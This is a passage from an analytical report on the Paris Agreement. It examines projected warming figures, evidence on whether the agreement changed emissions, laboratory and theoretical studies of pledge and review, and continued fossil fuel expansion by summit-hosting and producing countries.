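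In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from the Convention itself. The withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice, so it cannot become final before January 2027, and the United States was still a party during COP31. Leaving the Convention would make it harder to rejoin the Paris Agreement, which only parties to the Convention can join. American lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the Convention under the Senate's 1992 approval or would need a new vote.

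No other government followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement between 2017 and 2021. It is difficult to say whether the others stayed because the agreement's obligations are light or in spite of the American example.

### Projected warming from 2015 to 2026

The main yearly check on the combined pledges is the *Emissions Gap Report*, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes outside the treaty process. It compares projected emissions with the levels needed to meet the agreement's temperature goals. The Climate Action Tracker, run by two research groups, does similar work country by country. Both give one estimate of warming under existing policies and another that assumes governments keep all their promises, and news coverage often mixes up the two.

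At the time of the Paris Agreement, projected warming this century was just under 4°C under the policies then in place and 3–3.5°C under the pledges, according to UNEP's *排出ギャップ報告書2025* (2025), the Japanese translation of the previous year's summary. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) gives UNEP's new figures as 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C under the pledges. Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London and a co-author of the report, adds the most hopeful case, in which every government also reaches its net-zero target, removing as much greenhouse gas as it emits. The last column comes from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

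| What governments do | UNEP, around 2015 | UNEP, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | just under 4°C | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Deliver their NDCs in full | 3–3.5°C | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Also reach their net-zero targets | | 2.1°C | 2.1°C, or 1.9°C counting every announced target |

The two organisations define their figures slightly differently. The tracker gives a central estimate, with an even chance of more warming or less. *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (Jendrischik, 2026) explains that UNEP's 2.8°C is the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, with about one chance in three of exceeding it this century and one in ten of exceeding 3.4°C.

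The COP31 draft states that "the Paris Agreement is working" and cites a fall in expected warming from more than 4°C before the agreement, on some projections, to around 2.6°C. This comparison overstates the improvement because the first figure was based on the policies in place at the time, while the second assumes that every government meets its pledges. Expected warming has fallen by about 1°C when both figures are based on policies, and by between about 0.4 and 0.9°C when both are based on pledges.

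Most of that improvement came early. *World goes over climate cliff* (Beament, 2026) reports that the tracker's estimate for current policies was 2.7°C every year from 2021 to 2024, 2.6°C in 2025 and 2.7°C again in 2026. The tracker's analysts say collective action has been stalled for five years, and they attribute the latest rise mostly to revised data.

UNEP's series appears to improve later, with projected warming under current policies falling from 3.1°C in the 2024 edition to 2.8°C in the 2025 edition. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* attributes a third of that drop to a change in UNEP's method. The pledge-based projections fell too, but the change in method accounted for 0.1°C of that fall, and the coming American withdrawal was about to offset another 0.1°C. The new NDCs had "barely moved the needle", according to the *Emissions Gap Report 2025*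 (2025), which still counted the American NDC because Trump's notice of withdrawal had not yet taken effect. The 2026 projection for full delivery of the pledges is worse than the 2025 one because it excludes the American NDC and uses revised estimates of past emissions. The tracker had already removed the American targets in 2025, and estimates that doing so adds 0.06–0.07°C.

Temperatures in 2100 depend on decades of policy that nobody has written yet, so emissions in 2035 are a firmer test. According to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), full delivery of the new NDCs would cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. The lowest path back to 1.5°C that UNEP still considers possible requires a 45% cut over the same period. That averages 5.7% a year for ten years, the rate at which fossil CO2 emissions fell in the first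 year of the pandemic. Warming would still peak at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century on that path, and returning to 1.5°C would rely on removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air by 2100.

UNEP changed its benchmark in 2026. Earlier editions used paths on which emissions started falling around 2020 and warming barely passed 1.5°C. The gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes against the new path, but would have been 25 billion against the earlier ones. Rogelj warns that the smaller gap is not a sign of progress, since it shrank only because the better outcome is now out of reach.

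The UN climate secretariat separately estimates that the plans of 154 countries would bring emissions 6% below the 2019 level by 2035, or 9% if poorer countries also received the support that some of their targets depend on (Agence France-Presse, *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, Muser Press, 2026). Its figures look much worse than UNEP's partly because they start from 2019, when emissions were lower than in 2025. They also use the older benchmark of a 60% cut.

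Many governments are on course to miss their targets, though none of this assumes that they will. Rogelj observes that the countries on track have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce anyway. China is the clearest case. In 2020 it promised 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030, and it passed that figure in 2024. In its newest plan, it promises to cut emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035 but does not specify the level or date of that peak. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, told reporters that governments had tried three times to deliver on Paris and that "each time they have landed off target", according to Health Policy Watch.

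### How much of the improvement did Paris cause?

UNEP credits the agreement with a pivotal role in lowering projected warming, and with encouraging renewable energy and net-zero pledges. UNEP is a UN body judging a UN treaty, but the larger problem is that projected warming can fall for many reasons. Almost every country joined the agreement in its first years, so economists cannot compare members with non-members, as they did for Kyoto, and have tried several other methods instead.

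Old forecasts can serve as an estimate of emissions without the agreement. *The G20 Emission Projections to 2030 Improved Since the Paris Agreement, but Only Slightly* (Nascimento, Kuramochi and Höhne, 2022) compares projections made in 2015, based on the policies of that time, with projections made in 2021 by the same method. Using the same method avoids one of the problems in UNEP's series. The newer projections put G20 emissions in 2030 almost 15% lower, or about 6 billion tonnes. Roughly a quarter of the change came from the pandemic, and the rest reflected new policies, better prospects for clean technology and lower expectations of economic growth. The comparison cannot show which of the new policies governments would have adopted without Paris. Some of the improvement may also reflect errors in the 2015 projections. According to UNEP's 2026 summary, fossil fuel use has grown more slowly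 than forecasters expected ten years ago, and wind and solar have exceeded even the most optimistic predictions. Cheap solar power could therefore explain much of the progress that supporters credit to Paris.

Another approach is to estimate the effect of national climate laws. Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in Greenhouse Gas Emissions from National Climate Legislation*, did this for 133 countries from 1999 to 2016, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for shocks that hit all of them in the same year. They estimated that each law lowered a country's CO2 emissions per unit of GDP by about 0.8% a year in its first three years and 1.8% a year after that. Compared with the emissions their model predicts without the laws, the combined reduction by 2016 was 5.9 billion tonnes a year, more than the United States emitted. Governments tend to pass such laws when their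 economies are already moving away from coal, so the true effect could well be smaller.

The timing of national climate laws does not fit very well with the idea that Paris caused them. Iacobuta and colleagues (2018), in *National Climate Change Mitigation Legislation, Strategy and Targets*, tracked almost all parties to the Convention from 2007 to 2017. Climate laws and strategies spread quickly in the first half of that period, around the Copenhagen summit, then levelled off at about 70% of world emissions covered. Emissions targets spread fastest just before Paris and reached 89%. A summit deadline does seem to produce targets, which are what countries are asked for at the summit. In a study of 66 jurisdictions before Paris, Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins (2016) found that Kyoto had encouraged legislation only in countries with formal obligations under it. They also found that copying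 between countries mattered a great deal, though, and a framework in which every country publishes its plans could plausibly speed that up.

*The Pricing of Carbon Risk in Syndicated Loans* (Ehlers, Packer and de Greiff, 2022) compared the interest rates that banks charged firms with high and low emissions relative to their revenue. Firms with higher emissions paid significantly more after the Paris Agreement, but not before. Comparing the two groups accounts for anything that moved interest rates in general. Banks evidently thought stricter climate policy had become more likely. The premium was small compared with the risks that some borrowers faced, and other events around 2015 could have contributed to it.

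The best evidence for a distinct Paris effect is probably the spread of net-zero targets. The agreement set a goal of balancing emissions and removals in the second half of this century, and the Paris conference invited the UN's scientific panel on climate change to report on 1.5°C of warming. The panel's 2018 report put the date for net-zero CO2 at around 2050. Britain wrote that goal into law the next year, on advice from its official climate advisers that cited both the agreement and the report, and dozens of governments followed. Without Paris, the panel would not have received that invitation, and the small island states would have had much less leverage to press for the 1.5°C figure. In both sets of projections, these long-term targets lower projected warming by about half a degree. That reduction has not yet been secured, since most of the target dates are decades away and current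 policies would miss them.

Actual emissions have changed less. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that growth in total greenhouse gas emissions slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion. No study isolates how much of the slowdown is due to the Paris Agreement. The evidence is consistent with an effect on warming under current policies of close to zero or perhaps a few tenths of a degree, but it hardly supports crediting the agreement with the full 1°C.

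Supporters expected repeated rounds to ratchet pledges upward, and this is easier to check. Governments submitted stronger plans around the Glasgow summit of 2021, and the warming projected if all pledges were met fell. The round after the first global stocktake was the first to go through the complete cycle, and it barely changed that projection. The pandemic, an energy crisis and the change of government in Washington all came during those years, so the ratchet may have prevented a worse outcome. But the review has not yet visibly raised the largest emitters' pledges in any round.

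The American exit is a poor test of whether membership in the Paris Agreement restrains emissions, even though one large country left and the rest stayed. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, because of growing electricity demand and a revival of coal power. But the United States was still a party throughout 2025. The election that led to the exit had also already changed US energy policy, and membership did not prevent that during the year of notice.

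## Laboratory experiments and models of pledge and review

Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, so economists have had to create comparison groups in the laboratory. They pay volunteers to play a game in which each person can earn more at the group's expense. In some groups, players make pledges and review one another's, while in others they do neither. Because the experimenter assigns the rules, the comparison avoids the bias that arises when governments join only the agreements that suit them.

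### A climate game with poker chips

*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) describes a game modelled on the Paris Agreement. The researchers put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of five. Each student received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or give them to a common pool. The black chips stood for cheap emission cuts and the red ones for expensive measures, such as removing CO2 from the air. The instructions did not mention the climate.

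Each chip in the pool, of either colour, paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the pool held 50 chips or fewer at the end, everyone lost €20. Each chip above 50 steadily reduced the risk of that loss, which reached zero only when the group had given all 100 chips. Each student also had €19 that could not go into the pool, so nobody could finish in debt.

Each chip above 50 lowered the risk by one fiftieth. One fiftieth of €20 is €0.40, so giving one more red chip cost a student €1 and returned €0.45, including the €0.05 payment. The other four students also gained €0.45 each, bringing the group's total return to €2.25. Each student therefore wanted red chips in the pool but did better if someone else supplied them. Each ended with €14.50 if all five kept everything and €24 if all five gave everything.

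Giving a moderate amount could be worse than giving nothing. Each red chip among the first 50 chips given returned only €0.25 to the whole group, because it did not reduce the risk. A group that gave its cheap chips first had to give 62 chips before its members could expect to be better off than if they had all given nothing.

The students each proposed a target for the group, and the middle proposal became the target. Each then announced a pledge. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. The students gave chips in two rounds and saw the results of the first before the second began. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two rounds of giving, or at the end. Everyone in the group saw the average grades, which had no effect on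 payment.

Grading had more effect on targets and pledges than on the number of chips given. Students who expected grades after the pledges or at the end proposed targets about 13 chips higher than students without grading. Higher targets led to higher pledges. Groups gave the most when grading came at the end, about 69 chips compared with 58 without grading, an increase of 19%. That cut the chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. If grading had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in nine (P = .112). Giving did not clearly increase in the other two versions.

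Only nine or ten groups played each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of review. If the 19% difference is real, students must have given more because they expected the grades, since the grades arrived too late for them to change anything.

In all four versions, average pledges fell short of the target and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Low pledges predicted contributions much better than high pledges did. Students who pledged little almost always gave little, while those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes almost nothing.

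Eleven of the 39 groups gave at least 75 chips, and six gave 50 or fewer. The failing groups usually had one or two free riders, players who gave five chips or fewer in the first round. The other members saw this and held back in the second round. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that governments should keep pledge and review but add agreements that give free riders a reason to change, for example through trade or shared technology.

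### Pledges that participants kept

The Magdeburg students played for money only once, after three practice rounds. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, gave their participants 18 paid rounds and tested financial penalties as well. They recruited 371 people in Singapore, who played online in groups of three. In each round, a player chose to produce between 0 and 40 units and earned money for each one. Production by all three raised the risk of a disaster that wiped out a player's earnings for the round:

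risk = (total production ÷ 100)²

The risk of disaster was 36% at a total of 60 units and 64% at 80. Players who cared only about their own earnings would produce 25.8 units each, with a 60% risk. The group would do best if each player produced 19.2 units, with a 33% risk.

After three rounds without an agreement, each group played under one of six sets of rules. Where the rules included pledges, each player proposed a personal ceiling for the next three rounds, and the group voted on all the ceilings together. Each player then decided whether to join, as governments decide whether to ratify a treaty. Under the penalty rules, members who exceeded their ceiling paid 8 currency units for each extra unit, less than the 12 it had earned them. Under the rating rules, players gave one another reputation points, and the organisers had a tree planted in the name of each group's top scorer.

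| Rules | Average production per player | Joined the agreement | Pledged less than they produced before | Production within the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23.5 | | | |
| Ratings only | 23.2 | | | |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and ratings | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and penalties | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, penalties and ratings | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

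The last two columns cover only the players who joined. None of the differences in production is statistically significant, and the risk of disaster was between 50% and 53% under every set of rules. The average pledge was between 25.4 and 26.3 units, depending on the rules, which is close to what a purely selfish player would produce. Penalties made players more likely to keep their pledges, but a player could avoid being penalized by setting a high ceiling or by not joining. Ratings also seem to have made pledges weaker, though the evidence for this is weaker under a stricter statistical test. The 36 countries in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period had a similar record, with full compliance and a combined target that required little of them.

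Del Ponte and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found several in which non-binding pledges had not increased contributions. The evidence on disapproval was more mixed. In some games, letting players express disapproval without affecting anyone's earnings raised contributions, but only for a few rounds, while in others it made no difference. Open conversation, which governments have for two weeks at every COP, seems to have worked somewhat better.

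### Rules that raised cooperation

Pledge and review did help in Lippert and Tremewan's *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (2021). People in Auckland played in pairs, with a new partner in each of 20 rounds. Each player had 12 units, and every unit given returned three-quarters of a unit to each player, so the giver lost a quarter of a unit while the pair together received one and a half. In the ordinary version, players gave what they liked. In the simplest version with review, they made pledges, looked at both, and voted. The pledges took effect only if both players accepted them, and otherwise each kept their 12 units.

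Players gave 5.5 units on average with review and 2.6 without it. Contributions also held steady over the 20 rounds with review but dwindled in the ordinary version. A generous pledge carried little risk, because a player could reject the deal if the partner offered too little. Many people in such experiments are willing to give if others do, and the vote let them find out whether others would before they contributed.

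Lippert and Tremewan suggest that the Paris procedure may therefore be useful. But in their game, players can veto pledges during review, and a pledge that both players accept is carried out automatically. Under the Paris Agreement, governments cannot reject each other's NDCs and do not have to meet their own. Their result is better evidence for conditional deals, in which a state acts only if others do too. The Kyoto Protocol had a weak form of this condition, since it took effect only once enough countries had ratified it.

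In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) varied what the players negotiated. Their groups in Munich had four members with different resources, costs and benefits. Some groups made individual pledges, as under Paris. Others tried to agree on a separate figure for each member, roughly as governments did before Kyoto. The rest negotiated a single minimum contribution for everyone, and the lowest proposal applied to all members who had joined the talks.

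With a single minimum, a player who raises the lowest proposal raises everyone's contribution. Above 50 chips in the chip game, a student who raises only her own contribution by one red chip spends €1 and gets back €0.45. If her increase made all five students give one more red chip, she would still spend €1 but get back five times €0.45, or €2.25.

When the experimenters enforced the commitments, groups with a single minimum gave 83% of the best possible amount, compared with 45% under individual pledges and 48% under separately negotiated figures. Without enforcement, the results were 52%, 34% and 34% respectively. Players who made unenforced individual pledges promised 65% of the best amount and gave about half of what they promised. Groups that tried to negotiate separate figures did poorly mainly because their talks often failed. Only 43% of the enforced negotiations ended in agreement.

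This experiment favours a common commitment over individual pledges, but no groups played without commitments, so it does not show whether individual pledges are better than none. A single minimum would also be hard to negotiate at a COP. Among nearly 200 countries, the lowest proposal could be close to zero, and developing countries refused any new commitments at Berlin in 1995. To deal with unwilling countries, Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that a few large economies start with a minimum carbon price, then use trade measures and financial support to bring in others.

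### From students to governments

In these games a student decides alone, within minutes and with perhaps €20 at stake, whereas a government answers to voters and companies and deals with the same foreign governments for decades. Barrett and Dannenberg accept that their experiment can't predict what will happen after Paris, but it can show whether a rule changes people's behaviour when everything else stays the same.

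Several of the differences make cooperation harder for states. There are far more of them, and the temptation to leave the work to others generally grows with group size. Their pledges are also harder to compare than the students' chips, because governments state them in total emissions, emissions per unit of GDP or cuts against a forecast. A cut in one country can also move production to another, as economists studying Kyoto suspected.

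Other differences from the game could help states. They can retaliate in trade and turn a pledge into a law that binds the next government. The game's chips also never became cheaper, whereas the price of solar panels fell as countries bought more of them. A pledge that led to early purchases could have made later cuts easier, and a game with fixed prices would leave out that effect.

The percentages from these experiments should therefore not be applied to real emissions. The weak effect of grading is still informative, because the Magdeburg students had perfect information about one another and received an immediate verdict. Governments reviewing NDCs have neither, so disapproval alone is unlikely to influence them much more. The experiments provide much less evidence on whether pledges work through legislation or technology, because none of the games included either.

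### Harstad's bargaining model

The economist Bård Harstad developed a model at the University of Oslo that shows when self-interested countries might pledge more than they would do anyway. In the model, published in *A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining* (Harstad, 2022), each country proposes only its own contribution, and all must then approve the full set. If any country refuses, they start again after a delay that leaves them worse off.

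If every country knows how patient the others are, the pledges fall to business as usual. Suppose everyone expects a country to pledge 10 units next round. It can offer slightly less now, because the others would rather accept than wait. But then nobody can expect 10 units next round either, and the same reasoning keeps lowering the pledge until the country offers only what suits it.

Uncertainty changes this result. If a country does not know how much the others dislike delay, each reduction in its pledge increases the chance that someone refuses, so it offers more as insurance. With two countries, the first country's pledge is the one that maximises

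U₁ × U₂ʷ

where U₁ and U₂ are the two countries' gains compared with having no deal, and w is the weight that the first country gives to the second country's gain. If w is 0, the first country considers only itself. If w is 1, its pledge gives equal weight to both gains, as in the standard economic model of a negotiated compromise. The weight rises with uncertainty about the other country's patience. It falls if the same events make both countries patient or impatient at the same time. Extra countries also raise pledges, since any one of them might refuse.

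This mechanism depends on the power to refuse. Harstad points to Copenhagen, where a few objectors prevented the conference from adopting the Accord. The threat of refusal was real before the Paris Agreement, but it is much weaker now that each government can submit an NDC without anyone's approval. The model may therefore explain the pledges of 2015 better than those of 2025. The Auckland experiment also tested uncertainty and found the opposite of the prediction. Contributions were 3.3 units when players did not know in advance what they and their partners would receive if the deal failed, compared with 5.5 when they did. Some players accepted deals that cost them money but helped their partner, which reduced the pressure to pledge generously.

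A companion paper, *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2020), considers which countries would join. With the same members, pledge and review produces smaller emissions cuts than Kyoto-style bargaining, less investment in renewable energy, and lower welfare for everyone. But light obligations attract more members, so the total cuts can be larger. Kyoto-style bargaining does better if most of the countries that matter would join a demanding treaty anyway. Kyoto covered only about a quarter of world emissions, which supports the case for a broad agreement. That case holds only if members pledge at least somewhat more than business as usual, and most of the players in Singapore did not.

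### Leaders who also face voters

Harstad treats each country as a single decision-maker. *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision* (Melnick, 2025) instead models a leader who wants to be re-elected. Some leaders are "honest" and share the typical voter's preferences, while others are "captured" by interests such as the fossil-fuel industry. Voters can't tell which kind they have. The leader makes an ambitious or a modest pledge, with no direct penalty for either, and an international body publishes a report on the pledge. The leader then decides how much to do, and voters see an imperfect measure of the result before the election.

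An ambitious pledge is evidence that a leader is honest only if honest leaders make such pledges more often than captured ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of leaders are honest, and that 90% of honest leaders and 30% of captured leaders make ambitious pledges. Out of 100 leaders, 36 honest and 18 captured ones would then pledge ambitiously, so a voter who saw such a pledge could put the chance of honesty at two in three. But captured leaders would notice the advantage and copy the honest ones. Once both kinds make ambitious pledges equally often, the chance is back at 40% and voters can't learn anything about a leader's type from the pledge.

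Melnick shows that this is the model's equilibrium, and that leaders then make the same effort as they would without pledges. Leaders of both kinds still do more than they would privately prefer, because voters judge them by results. More accurate reports on the pledges do not help, since the pledges contain no information about the leader. Melnick suggests that international bodies could do more by helping voters see what policies have achieved.

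The result depends on the assumption that pledges are free and that a broken one brings no separate punishment. Supporters of the Paris Agreement expect some punishment, in the form of public criticism usually called naming and shaming. Melnick and Smith (2024), in *Shaming Paris*, add it to a related model, in which foreign governments shame a country if its results fall below its pledge. When they can measure the results exactly, a government keeps its pledge up to a limit of

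1/c + √(2s/c)

where c represents how costly effort is to the government and s is the cost of being shamed. The first term, 1/c, is the effort that the government would choose without a pledge, and the second is the extra effort that it will make to avoid shame. If c is 1 and s is 0.5, the government prefers an effort of 1 and will keep any pledge up to 2. Above that limit it accepts the shame and goes back to 1, so an overambitious pledge achieves no more than having none. Because of the square root, shame has to become four times as costly to double the extra effort.

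A party that favours climate action can use a pledge to push its opponents into doing more if they win the next election. A party that opposes climate action may also have a reason to pledge boldly. It would ignore the pledge in office, but voters would expect its greener rival to honour it and might vote against that rival to avoid the cost. Melnick and Smith describe how Boris Johnson's Conservative government promised in 2020 to cut British emissions by at least 68% from 1990 levels by 2030, and how in 2023 Rishi Sunak, a later Conservative prime minister, postponed the end of petrol-car sales. They interpret the delay as an attempt to present the Conservatives as cheaper than Labour. Sunak still lost the 2024 election, which was mostly about other issues.

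### Evidence on naming and shaming

Whether shaming hurts a real government depends partly on its own citizens. Tingley and Tomz (2022) tested this with survey experiments in the United States, in which only some respondents read that foreign countries had criticised a government over its climate record. Melnick and Smith cite their main finding, that foreign criticism increased public support for climate commitments. The effect was larger when the government had kept part of its promise than when it had done nothing, and governments could weaken it by defending themselves.

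Dannenberg and colleagues (2023) asked people who work on climate policy about naming and shaming, and most considered it a useful way to enforce the Paris Agreement. They expected it to work best in countries with strong political institutions, a public that worries about climate change, and ambitious, credible targets. If they are right, it would have the least effect on a government that has pledged little and faces few complaints at home. Both studies measure opinions, and neither shows that criticism has lowered any country's emissions.

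## New oil, gas and coal projects in countries that signed and hosted

Governments' climate plans under the Paris Agreement mostly deal with emissions inside their own borders. As the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Best Practice Elements of Roadmaps for a Global Just Transition* (2026) points out, most plans leave out the production of the fuels that cause those emissions. The initiative is a campaign group, but here it is describing what the plans contain. A government can therefore keep a pledge to make deep cuts while opening new oil fields in the same decade.

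### How a country can meet its target and export more fuel

National emissions totals exclude CO2 from burning exported fuel. Norway therefore reports the CO2 from gas burned on its own platforms, while Germany reports the CO2 from Norwegian gas burned in German homes. This rule avoids double counting and makes each government responsible for emissions from the boilers and power stations it can regulate.

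Norway emitted about 45 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2024, roughly 12% less than in 1990. It has pledged a cut of at least 55% by 2030, partly through cooperation with the EU. It also sells about 120 billion cubic metres of gas a year, which releases about 250 million tonnes of CO2 when burned, at a little over 2 kg per cubic metre. Its production of oil and similar liquids is about 2 million barrels a day, or 730 million a year, which adds about 290 million tonnes at roughly 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per barrel. Some of the oil becomes plastic and Norwegians burn a little of it themselves, so exported emissions are something like 500 million tonnes a year, more than ten times the emissions Norway counts against its target.

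Under the rule, exporting more can help a producer meet its target. In August 2023 the Norwegian government approved a plan by Equinor, the state-controlled oil company, to run its gas export plant near Hammerfest on electricity from the grid instead of gas turbines. Equinor expected this to cut emissions by about 850,000 tonnes a year, nearly 2% of the national total. The plant can then sell the gas that its turbines used to burn, and the buyers will release about the same amount of CO2 when they burn it. Norway gets closer to its target, but world emissions fall only if the extra gas replaces something dirtier, such as coal. Six weeks earlier, the government had approved 19 oil and gas projects worth more than 200 billion kroner.

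Norwegian ministers reply that if Norway pumped less, other countries would pump more, which is partly right. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated in 2018 that each barrel California left in the ground would reduce world oil use by between 0.2 and 0.6 barrels, because higher prices lead other producers to pump more but also discourage some driving and flying. If the same range held for Norway, pumping 10% less oil would lower world emissions by roughly 6 to 17 million tonnes a year. That is substantial compared with the 22 million tonnes or so that Norway needs to cut from its 2024 level to meet its 2030 target at home, though none of it would count towards the target.

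If every importing country set a strict target and met it, demand would fall, exporters would be unable to sell some of their fuel, and the accounting rule would do little harm. Producers who keep investing are in effect betting that importers will set weak targets or miss strict ones, which has been a reasonable bet so far.

### What producing countries plan to extract

Governments plan to produce 120% more fossil fuel in 2030 than would be consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, and 77% more than would be consistent with 2°C, according to Production Gap (2025). This excess is called the production gap. The 2023 figures were 110% and 69%. The Stockholm Environment Institute, Climate Analytics and the IISD run the research project that makes these estimates.

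The researchers start with official documents from major producing countries, such as energy ministries' outlooks and the targets of state companies. They convert tonnes of coal, barrels of oil and cubic metres of gas into the CO2 that the fuel would release, then scale the total up to the whole world. For comparison they take the middle of a set of published scenarios that stay within each warming limit without relying very heavily on removing CO2 from the air later. The gap is

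(planned production − production in the scenario) ÷ production in the scenario.

If the 1.5°C scenarios allow 100 units in 2030, governments plan 220.

The 2025 edition profiles 20 countries that produce about 80% of the world's fossil fuel. Seventeen of them plan to increase production of at least one fuel by 2030, and eleven now expect to produce more of at least one fuel in 2030 than they expected in 2023. Six are developing production plans in line with net-zero targets, up from four in 2023.

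Coal accounts for much of the headline figure. Planned coal production in 2030 is about 500% above the 1.5°C level, compared with 92% for gas and about 31% for oil. The scenarios cut coal first because power companies can replace it most easily. China mines more than half of the world's coal and burns nearly all of it at home, so the resulting CO2 appears in China's own accounts. The accounting rule helps explain expansion in Norway or Australia, but the largest part of the gap has more to do with weak targets.

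Plans are also poor forecasts. A ministry may publish an ambitious figure to attract investors, and exporters may all assume they will win customers from one another. India once aimed to mine 1.5 billion tonnes of coal a year by 2020 and mined about half that. Forecasts can also be too low. Official American forecasts before the shale boom did not anticipate that US oil output would more than double. The production gap is therefore best read as a measure of what governments say they want. By that measure, they moved slightly further from the Paris goals in the two years after they agreed in Dubai to transition away from fossil fuels.

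An estimate that counts only existing projects doesn't depend on whether planned ones go ahead. Oil Change International's *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026) estimates that the world's existing extraction projects would cause nearly seven times the emissions left in the 1.5°C budget. The group campaigns against fossil fuels, and owners may close some of these mines and fields early if prices fall. But based on this estimate, the 1.5°C limit looks out of reach even if nobody approves another project.

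### Where the money goes

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich, energy-importing countries, estimated in *World Energy Investment 2025* that about $2.2 trillion would go to clean energy that year, twice the $1.1 trillion for oil, gas and coal. Its clean category is broad and includes power grids, nuclear plants and home insulation. Still, fossil fuels received about 30% more investment than the whole electricity sector in 2015, and by 2025 electricity received about 50% more than fossil fuels.

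The $1.1 trillion does not measure growth in supply, because a new oil or gas field can replace an old one without adding to total output. Fields lose pressure as they age, and the IEA found in a separate 2025 study that nearly 90% of upstream investment since 2019 had gone into offsetting the resulting decline in output. If companies stopped investing in fields, world oil output would fall by about 5.5 million barrels a day each year, roughly what Brazil and Norway produce together.

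Replacing every old field is still incompatible with rapid emissions cuts. In 2021 the IEA published a path to net-zero emissions by 2050 in which demand falls so fast that the world needs no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved. Companies have approved many since. Most of the money for them is private, but some is public, and in Glasgow a group of governments promised to stop providing public finance for fossil fuels abroad.

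### Four governments that led summits

Sultan Al Jaber presided over COP28 in Dubai while running ADNOC, the national oil company of the United Arab Emirates. In November 2022, ADNOC had decided to aim for a capacity of 5 million barrels a day by 2027 instead of 2030. On 5 October 2023, eight weeks before the summit opened, it gave final approval to Hail and Ghasha, an offshore gas development with about $17 billion in construction contracts. ADNOC said the project would operate with net-zero emissions, which covers extracting the gas but not burning it. In July 2024, ADNOC approved a plant at Ruwais to export liquefied gas.

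Azerbaijan hosted COP29 in November 2024, and President Ilham Aliyev told delegates that oil and gas were a gift from God. In April that year, BP and its partners had started up a new oil platform, Azeri Central East, in the Caspian Sea. In September they agreed with the state oil company to develop gas deep beneath the same oil fields. In June 2025 they approved a $2.9 billion project to extract more gas from Shah Deniz, the country's largest gas field.

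On 20 October 2025, three weeks before COP30 opened in the Amazonian city of Belém, Brazil's environment agency allowed Petrobras, the national oil company, to drill an exploratory well off the mouth of the Amazon. Brazil had also auctioned 19 exploration blocks in the same basin that June. Exploration is still far from production, and Petrobras might find nothing worth extracting. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva argues that oil revenue will help pay for the country's move to clean energy.

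Türkiye hosted COP31 and Australia led its negotiations. IISD's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records that governments in Belém welcomed this unusual arrangement. On 12 September 2025 Australia's environment minister gave final approval for the North West Shelf gas plant to operate until 2070. Six days later the government announced a target of cutting emissions by 62–70% from 2005 levels by 2035. Campaigners estimate the project's lifetime emissions at more than 4 billion tonnes, most of which customers abroad would release and report.

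The four cases suggest that leading a summit, with a good deal of hostile press attention, did not stop any of these governments from approving a project it wanted. That fits the laboratory finding that disapproval alone has little effect on what people contribute. The cases do not show that hosting encouraged the projects, since companies had worked on most of them for years and some of the decisions came before the country had the summit. An oil-producing host does not necessarily lead to a weak text, since the UAE presided over the strongest wording on fossil fuels that a COP has adopted.

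### The producers' case

Producing governments argue that they are meeting demand they did not create. Total consumption of coal, oil and gas has grown since the Paris Agreement, and a sudden cut in supply would raise prices long before it changed what people drive. The European Commission reinforced this argument after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when it signed an agreement to double EU gas imports from Azerbaijan by 2027. Azerbaijan, which later hosted COP29, was therefore expanding partly at Europe's request. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 gave importers another reason to want more suppliers, but also a reason to use less oil.

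Poorer producers add that they need the income and the energy. According to Gas Outlook's *COP30 ends weakly but with hope for external action*, Saudi Arabia, India and China argued in Belém that they still needed fossil fuels to grow their economies. Campaigners at the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative accept part of this argument in *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*, which says many low- and middle-income countries face pressure to extract more just to pay their debts. The argument is much less persuasive for Norway and Australia, which could afford to produce less.

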